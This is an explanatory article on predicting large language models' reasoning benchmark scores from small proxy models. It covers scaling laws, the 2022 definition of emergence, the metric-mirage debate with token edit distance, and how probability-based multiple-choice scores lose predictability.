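# Predicting Large-Model Reasoning Performance from Small Proxy Models

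## Forecasting a large model's benchmark score from small ones

Training a large language model is slow and expensive, so developers would like to know before they pay for it how well the model will reason, such as how many mathematics problems it will solve or how many working programs it will write. A common approach is to train a much smaller model, called the proxy model, measure something on it, and extrapolate to the large one, called the target model. The quantity measured on the proxy model is the proxy metric, which may be different from the one researchers want to predict for the target model.

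Forecasting from small models can save considerable money. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $50,000 to train one 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, and the largest models cost far more. But small models often do no better than guessing on reasoning tests, so their scores give little basis for predicting a large model's score.

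### Pretraining, compute and loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Throughout the run, developers save copies of the parameters, called intermediate checkpoints, which range from nearly untrained to finished.

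Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the average negative log-likelihood (minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token), in nats per token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss at that token is 0.69 nats. If it gave a probability of one in ten, the loss is 2.30 nats.

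The usual measure of a training run's size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, compute is about 6 × N × D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. A model with one billion parameters ("1B") and 100 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^20 operations.

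Loss falls with compute in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law: each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided data is not the bottleneck. For compute, when the developer divides it well between parameters and data, the exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that is still the standard one, known as the Chinchilla formula after their model:

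L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is a floor that scale cannot remove, and the middle and last terms are the penalties for finite model size and finite data. Once E is subtracted, a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extrapolate.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but extrapolates worse as the gap in compute widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical rule because its slope can change from one regime to another.

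Loss may fall smoothly because it averages over a huge number of small, abrupt drops. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer dropped late, and the distribution of those times approximately followed a power law. When Wang and colleagues added up the drops, they recovered the slope of the overall loss curve.

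Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two statistics of the text to predict how fast loss falls as training data grows. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs more data to detect a weaker correlation, so more data lets it use longer contexts. If correlations fade with distance at exponent β, and uncertainty about the next token shrinks with context length at exponent γ, then loss should fall with data at exponent γ/(2β). This prediction has no free parameters, and it matched the curves of models they trained on two small collections of text. It applies only when data is the limiting factor, and the origin of the power law is still an open question. The finding about single tokens matters more for forecasting, because average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual tokens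 changes suddenly, and a benchmark of a few hundred related problems may not average such changes away.

### How reasoning benchmarks are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. The evaluator usually puts a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and, for reasoning tasks, often has the model write out its steps before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in research on proxy models.

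| Benchmark | Content | Scoring | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Multiple choice | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder grade-school science questions | Multiple choice | About 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions that need everyday knowledge | Multiple choice | 20% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Exact match on the final answer | Near 0 |
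| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | Exact match on the final answer | Near 0 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions to write from a description | pass@k | Near 0 |

Multiple-choice benchmarks can be scored in two ways. The evaluator can show the model all the options and ask for a letter. Or the evaluator can leave the options out of the prompt, compute the probability the model gives to the text of each one, adjust for length, and count the item as right if the correct option scores highest. The second method, called the cloze format, suits small models better, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses it throughout its study of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

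Exact match gives 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth scores 0, the same as a nonsensical one.

For code, the evaluator runs the model's program against unit tests, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts per problem and computing one minus the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is too low on average.

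These tests are old by the field's standards. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K and 96% on ARC-Challenge in 2023. The tests remain useful for forecasting research because a university can afford to train models both below and above the scale at which scores begin to rise.

### The 2022 definition of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the field the term "emergent" for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have.

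One claim is sharpness, meaning that scores stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climb well above it. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 training operations, at 13 billion parameters, where scores jumped. On MMLU, three model families did no better than guessing at around 10^22 operations but scored well above chance at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

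The other claim is that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed it. Because scores had stayed flat as the models grew, GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a different kind of model. Their diagnosis was wrong, since Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters with the same general design.

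Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that this definition added unpredictability and the size of the jump to older ideas of emergence in physics. According to *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues inferred partly from the sharp transition that prediction is impossible. That inference is weak, since water also freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A steep rise in a score is predictable if some other measurement on small models changes first. Noise can also hide the slope of a gradual rise and make it unpredictable. It is also disputed whether the sharpness is real or, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, comes from all-or-nothing metrics.

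Emergence, in its neutral sense, is a pattern in which smaller models score at chance or near zero and larger ones score above that, whatever the cause. The point of emergence is the scale or pretraining loss at which the score first rises above this floor, and it can vary between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

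### What a small model's accuracy looks like on MATH500

Koh and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on data from the same source, using checkpoints at every 250 billion tokens up to 3,750 billion. On MATH500, the larger models improved steadily as training went on, but the 1B model's accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints, and a straight line fitted to its scores sloped downwards. Taken at face value, that line would suggest that more training data makes a model worse at mathematics.

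The 1B model's accuracy barely predicted a 13B model's accuracy after the same number of tokens. Koh and colleagues' best-fitting curve explained about 13% of the variance, even on the points used to fit it.

Even a 7B model in the same study solved only 2.8% of MATH500 (14 of 500 problems) after training on a trillion tokens. If each problem is an independent trial, the standard error on that score is about 0.7 percentage points, or nearly four problems. A 1B model scores even closer to zero, and a real improvement of two or three problems is hard to distinguish from noise. With 15 checkpoints and such a weak trend, chance alone can make the fitted line slope up or down.

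The 1B model was nevertheless learning something relevant. The probability it assigned to the benchmark's written solutions rose smoothly over the same period, and Koh and colleagues based their forecasting method, rBridge, on this observation. Without such a method, they write, developers often resort to proxy models of up to 15 billion parameters, which loses much of the savings from using a small model.

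### Three different forecasts

"Predicting performance" can mean at least three things, and a method that is good at one may be poor at another.

The most direct forecast is of the target model's accuracy, for example that it will score 62% on GSM8K. The error is naturally measured in percentage points. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group. However, OpenAI included only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates reliably. It also left out the 15 hardest problems.

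When every available model scores at chance, the task is to predict the point of emergence, which is the pretraining loss at which the score will begin to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) pose this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They use loss as the scale because models of different sizes tend to score alike when their losses are equal. The prediction error is therefore measured as a difference in nats or a multiple of compute. Even a correct prediction doesn't show how high the score will eventually go.

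To rank candidates, one only has to predict which will turn out better. Magnusson and colleagues built the standard test of this by training models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the target model does; guessing gives 50%. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly for a 1-billion-parameter target. Eight methods that extrapolate a curve from scores at several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

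A proxy can rank datasets well without predicting their scores accurately, and the reverse is also true, which helps explain that last result. A proxy that overstates every score by ten points still ranks the datasets perfectly. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports that the 1B models trained on the 25 datasets in this test have average scores within 7.6 points of each other. Forecasts that miss by only two points can therefore put many pairs in the wrong order. The same paper warns that even a proxy with high decision accuracy can lead a developer who trains only on the top-ranked dataset to make the worst possible choice. A proxy that placed the worst dataset first and ordered all the others correctly would get 24 of the 300 pairs wrong and score 92%, higher than proxies of any size scored in the test.

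Pretraining loss is a poor guide for ranking finished models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Different users need different forecasts. A team choosing training data needs a ranking, but not exact scores. A company deciding whether a larger run is worth the money, or an investor in that company, needs a predicted accuracy. Policymakers and safety teams have the hardest case, because the capabilities that Snell and colleagues name as concerns, including deception and help with biological weapons and malicious software, may be absent from every current model. They most need to know the point at which such a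 capability will emerge, far enough ahead to prepare. OpenAI cited safety as a reason to register forecasts before large training runs begin, and said it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

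## Exact match, token edit distance and the claim that emergence is an effect of the metric

A model's score can jump even when the model improves gradually, because an all-or-nothing metric gives almost no credit until nearly every part of an answer is right. In 2022, the team that built BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, noticed that some jumps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

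Schaeffer et al. (2023) accept that large models can do things that small ones cannot, but they dispute that the change is sharp and unpredictable. In their view, researchers create that impression mainly by choosing a metric that distorts a smooth improvement, and using too few test questions or too few large models strengthens it.

### From smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument begins with the power law for loss. Suppose that the average loss per answer token of a model with N parameters is

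loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one has no floor. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where each question has one right answer and a perfect model would have no uncertainty left. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do.

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the chance that a token is correct:

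p = e^(−loss)

As loss falls towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1. If the answer is L tokens long, exact match requires all L to be right, whereas the expected number of wrong tokens simply adds up the chance of an error at each position:

exact match ≈ p^L

expected token errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures behave very differently.

| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match | Expected token errors |
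|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 74% | 0.3 |

Raising token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors and increases exact match by less than three percentage points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors but increases exact match by 32 points. One more percentage point of token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match near p = 0.5 and more than 7 points near p = 0.97.

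Longer answers make the curve steeper. At p = 0.9, a model gets 90% of one-token answers right, 59% of five-token answers and 12% of twenty-token answers.

p^L is a smooth curve that stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A researcher who knew p for several small models could extrapolate it to predict when exact match would start to climb, but the exact-match scores alone would not be enough, because they would all be zero.

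### What the formula assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that tokens are right or wrong independently of each other, though they acknowledge that this is false. For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance of an exact match if each one is the chance of the right token given that all the earlier ones were right, and if the model samples its answer from those probabilities. The independence assumption matters when one average p is used for every token of every question. That is correct only if all tokens are equally hard and a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere no more likely.

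If some tokens are harder than others, exact match is lower than the formula predicts. For example, if eight of the ten tokens are always correct and the other two each have a 50% chance of being correct, the average p is 0.9, but exact match is 25% instead of 35%. Tokens in arithmetic also vary in difficulty. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) shows that models learn the outer digits of a product early and the middle digits late. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9, while the 7 depends on two other products and a carry.

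If some questions are harder than others, exact match is higher than predicted, sometimes by a lot. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.41 on the other half. The average p is 0.7 and the model makes an average of three errors per answer, the same as in the second row of the table. But exact match is 45%, not 2.8%, because nearly all the errors fall on the harder questions and most answers to the easier ones contain none. Converting an average error count into an exact-match score therefore also requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

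Recent models also depart from the formula. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight kinds of long, repetitive task, such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. They report that a formula with independent errors fits such data poorly. Their own error model assumes that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next, accumulate until they cross a threshold. It predicts accuracy close to 100% on short tasks, then a decline that follows a power of the length and is eventually slower than the exponential decline of p^L. The result does not overturn the 2023 findings, because the three language models tested write out their reasoning before they answer, unlike the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. But it is a reason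 to check p^L before applying it to current models.

Token count may also be the wrong measure of length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. It proposes separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest, so that the chance of a correct answer depends mainly on the number of key tokens. The paper describes this model as a synthesis of other people's results and does not fit it to a benchmark.

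### How a small test set hides low accuracy

A model with p = 0.5 on ten-token answers should get about one in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero. The test would need about 3,000 questions to give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. The smallest difference a test can measure is one divided by the number of questions, so a 100-question test has no possible score between 0 and 1%. Models with true accuracies of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5% will usually all score 0 and appear to lack the ability completely, even though the best is fifty times as accurate as the worst.

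This problem is separate from the curvature of p^L. A bigger test would show that the small models' accuracy is above zero, but on ordinary axes the later climb would be just as steep. Counting token errors helps with both problems. The same 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens, of which about 500 would be wrong at p = 0.5 and about 300 at p = 0.7, a difference that is easy to measure. Sampling many answers to each question also improves the resolution.

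### How token edit distance works

Token edit distance (TED) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer into the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted it from Levenshtein distance, which counts the same operations on characters. A lower distance is better, and zero means an exact match.

Take 4237 + 5487 = 9724, and suppose that each digit is one token.

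| Model's answer | Exact match | Wrong positions | TED | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 9714 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Replace the 1 with 2 |
| 97240 | 0 | 0, plus one extra digit | 1 | Delete the 0 |
| 7249 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Insert 9 at the start, delete 9 at the end |

The last row shows how TED differs from the simple count of errors, L(1 − p). The simple count compares the answers position by position, so a shift by one place makes every digit wrong, whereas TED can realign the digits. The answer 7249 is therefore a counterexample to Schaeffer and colleagues' treatment of the simple count as a lower bound on TED, which they justify on the grounds that insertions and deletions can only add to the total. Extra text has the opposite effect, because a model that puts the right number in a sentence can have a TED larger than the length of the correct answer.

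The loss may also understate how many errors the model makes when it writes its own answer. The loss at each token is calculated with all the earlier tokens correct, but when the model writes the answer itself, an early mistake can cause later ones.

TED also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If 9724 were a single token, any other one-token answer would have a TED of 1, and the metric would give no more partial credit than exact match. Comparisons of TED are therefore safest between models that share a tokenizer. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) criticises token-level edit distance for this dependence, and adds that replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" gives the same distance as replacing it with "Party".

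### The test on GPT-3 arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of emergence. They had GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples.

For answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with token edit distance (TED), the scores improved gradually with model size. TED increased roughly in proportion to answer length, as L(1 − p) predicts.

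Additional test questions then made it possible to measure lower accuracies. Every model scored above chance on both tasks, including those that had appeared unable to do them. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues are unconvinced. They point out that some of the TED curves are uneven and that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for the claimed match with their formula. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot of the larger test, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next look gentle.

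p^L itself predicts a steep climb in accuracy on ordinary axes, which weakens the complaint about the axis. The lack of a quantitative test is more serious. There are only four model sizes, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the data provide little evidence about how accuracy changes between sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not use the three smaller models to forecast the accuracy of the largest, which would have been the most direct test of whether the jump was predictable.

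### The meta-analysis of BIG-Bench

Emergence should appear under most reasonable metrics for a given task if it comes from the models, but mostly under a few metrics if it comes from the choice of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on published BIG-Bench results because most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were private.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses BIG-Bench's emergence score, which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. The typical change is the square root of the median squared change. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the typical change is 10 points, so the emergence score is 8.5. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence.

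Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its score was above 100, according to Berti and colleagues, who argue that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too. But Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition, had labelled by hand. In that list, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of cases involved either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This result doesn't depend on the threshold, but a metric that BIG-Bench uses very often would account for many of the cases even if it had no special tendency to produce jumps.

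A more direct check is to change the metric and keep the task and the models the same. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available. They replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and the jumps disappeared. The check covered only three tasks by Berti and colleagues' count, and one of them did not look emergent under the original metric either. The p^L formula does not apply to multiple-choice grade, because the model only has to pick one option. The grade jumps when the probability of the correct option rises above that of the strongest alternative.

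Chance may also explain some of the reported cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the 2023 paper gives about a million). With that many curves, a few are likely to show a jump by accident.

### Creating emergence in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to produce emergence in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt new abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

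Requiring several correct answers at once can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. In one experiment, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters, but their performance appeared to jump when they had to classify three in a row correctly. A convolutional network that read handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

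Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to nearly one over a short period.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that any particular jump in a language model has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to some of the cases reported so far, and write that language models may well have emergent abilities.

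### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric could explain the jump in performance in their 2022 paper on emergence. They took three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes its own answer, and scored them with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. The jump appeared under every metric, so they concluded that exact match could not fully explain it.

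Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric. Wei and colleagues' comparison included BLEU, a machine translation metric that combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference text. A four-word sequence matches only if all four words are right, so BLEU contains a term that is roughly p^4, where p is the chance of getting one word right. BLEU also multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero, and a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word sequences. In simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another metric in the comparison, both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues do not address BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are, although the jump also appeared under that metric.

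The mirage argument assumes that loss on the task falls smoothly as models grow. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks with LaMDA models. Loss fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, as the mirage argument predicts. But on the tasks with written answers, it began to fall faster at the point of emergence, forming an "elbow" in the curve. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes a large kink in the loss for one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. If the loss bends, the probability of the correct token, p, bends too, and changing the metric will not remove the bend.

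Later studies, including *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), have found thresholds under other continuous metrics. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

### What a nearly right answer is worth

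Wei also questions partial credit. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. He argues that any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary, and that exact match measures what users care about. Koyejo defends partial credit in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), saying that for 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34.

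For forecasting, the two positions are compatible. A proxy metric does not have to measure anything useful in itself, as long as it improves before exact match does and has a stable relationship with it. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the score people care about, but when he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

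TED does not measure numerical closeness, despite Koyejo's example. Berti and colleagues note that if a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724, it is wrong by 7,000 but has a TED of only 1, the same as if it had answered 9723, which is wrong by 1. They see this as evidence that TED measures similarity of form and is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. A reasonable defence of TED is that exact match depends on how many tokens are wrong, not on how far off the number is, and both answers are one token away from being right. A metric based on numerical distance would rate 9723 as almost perfect and 2724 as terrible, although exact match gives both of them 0.

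*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) reports a more damaging result. It tested whether TED tracks exact match on a BIG-Bench task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word. As compute increased, exact match stayed low and then rose sharply. TED improved steadily at first and then levelled off, so it was no longer informative about the larger models.

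Wu and Lo also divided the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. A good measure of progress should show models doing better on the easy ones. Above about 3 × 10^21 training operations, however, the three groups had almost the same TED, and sometimes the harder group had the better score. Across models, TED correlated only weakly with exact match. Even a perfect forecast of TED would therefore do little to help predict exact match on this task.

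It is unclear how far this applies to other tasks. Wu and Lo call the analysis preliminary, and edit distance seems especially unsuitable for unscrambling because the question already contains all the right letters. A model that copies "lpanet" from the question when the answer is "planet" is only two character edits away, even though it hasn't unscrambled anything. Copying the question earns much less credit in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had left unscrambling out of their own comparison of metrics because they considered exact match the only sensible way to score it.

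Wu and Lo looked for a better metric and tried one that compares numerical representations of the model's answer and the correct word, and gives zero if the answer contains a character that isn't in the word. It clearly separated the easy questions from the hard ones, but it also correlated poorly with exact match.

### Partial credit and reasoning

For reasoning benchmarks, the main worry is that a model can get part of an answer right by a method that will never produce the whole answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Asked for 592 × 392, which is 232,064, the models correctly and confidently predicted that the first digit was 2, but failed on the last digit, which requires only 2 × 2. A model multiplying step by step should find the last digit easier than the first. The models had probably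 learned to estimate the size of a product, which earns partial credit under token edit distance but does not lead to exact answers.

Partial credit still has some value. A model that estimates well has learned something about multiplication, and the GPT-3 results show that token errors can fall steadily on the way to correct answers. But a falling token edit distance could reflect better estimates, better formatting or better calculation, and only better calculation is likely to continue until every digit is right. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit would help to distinguish these causes.

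TED has a further limitation on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH500, where the final answer is often only a few tokens long. With L = 2, p^L is hardly steeper than p, so the length of the answer cannot explain a sharp rise in the score. The same logic may apply to the working before the answer, where every step has to be right and p would be the chance of a correct step. But TED can't easily measure those steps, because a correct solution may share very few tokens with the reference, and TED would then count many errors.

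Wei and colleagues question whether the mirage argument applies to reasoning steps, because all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance. Barak accepts the mathematics of the argument but doubts that it makes reasoning predictable. One mistake in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it, so success really does depend on getting many parts right together. To forecast success from those parts, researchers would need to know what they are, and for many real tasks they may not know until a model has solved them.

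## The probability a model gives to the correct answer

With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator doesn't have to decide what a partly right answer is worth, because they can calculate the probability the model gives to each option. The probability of the correct option can rise steadily long before the model picks it. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) relied on this when it used the Brier score.

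But a continuous score does not necessarily change predictably, or even gradually. Snell and colleagues still saw thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA under a probability-based metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where predictability is lost between pretraining loss and benchmark accuracy. They found that most of it is lost when the wrong options enter the calculation.

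### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The evaluator gives the model a question and works out how likely the model would be to continue with the text of each option. The calculation starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct option:

NLL(correct) = −ln P(correct option | question)

Unlike pretraining loss, it concerns a single answer to a single question. Reversing the logarithm gives the option's vocabulary probability:

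p_vocab(correct) = e^(−NLL(correct))

Here the correct option competes with everything else the model could have written, including paraphrases of the right answer and complete nonsense. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. This gives the correct option's share:

p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / (sum of p_vocab over all listed options)

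Accuracy and the Brier score both come from these shares. Accuracy on a question is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options:

Brier score = Σ (y_i − p_choices(i))²

where y_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that puts everything on the correct option scores 0, and one that puts everything on a single wrong option scores 2. Dividing the probability equally among four options gives 0.75.

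### How a model can improve and still get the question wrong

A larger model can give the correct option twice the probability that a smaller model did, while the most likely wrong option gains even more.

| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strongest wrong option | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Another wrong option | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another wrong option | 0.01 | 0.03 |
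| Total for the four options | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The same numbers then look like progress or decline, depending on how far the evaluator takes the calculation.

| Score for this question | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of the correct option (nats) | 2.30 | 1.61 | Better |
| Vocabulary probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 | Better |
| Share of the correct option | 0.50 | 0.40 | Worse |
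| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The decline already appears in the share, which is continuous, so accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring does not cause it. The decline carries over to the Brier score.

The correct option's vocabulary probability is the total probability of the four options multiplied by the correct option's share of that total. This is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 for the larger one. The larger total raises the log-likelihood by 0.92 nats and the smaller share lowers it by 0.22, for a net gain of 0.69. A model can raise the total by learning what kind of answer a question needs, such as the name of a planet, without learning which planet is right. Log-likelihood can therefore improve for a long time while accuracy stays at chance.

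Even the correct option's share of the probability only partly determines whether the model gets the question right. With four options, the model is always right if that share is above 0.5 and always wrong if it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. With a share of 0.4, for example, the model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5.

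### Measuring where predictability is lost

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on five model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT came in many sizes, but for the other three families the researchers mainly compared intermediate checkpoints of 7B models. The twelve benchmarks included ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage) and MathQA (mathematics word problems with listed answers).

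For each question and each score in the chain, they calculated the rank correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute brought a better score. They then compared how many questions had a high correlation under each score.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Converting log-likelihood into vocabulary probability left the rank correlations unchanged because it does not change the order of the models. Converting vocabulary probability into the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options cut the proportion of highly correlated questions to about 40%. Correlations were about as weak with the Brier score, and weaker still with accuracy.

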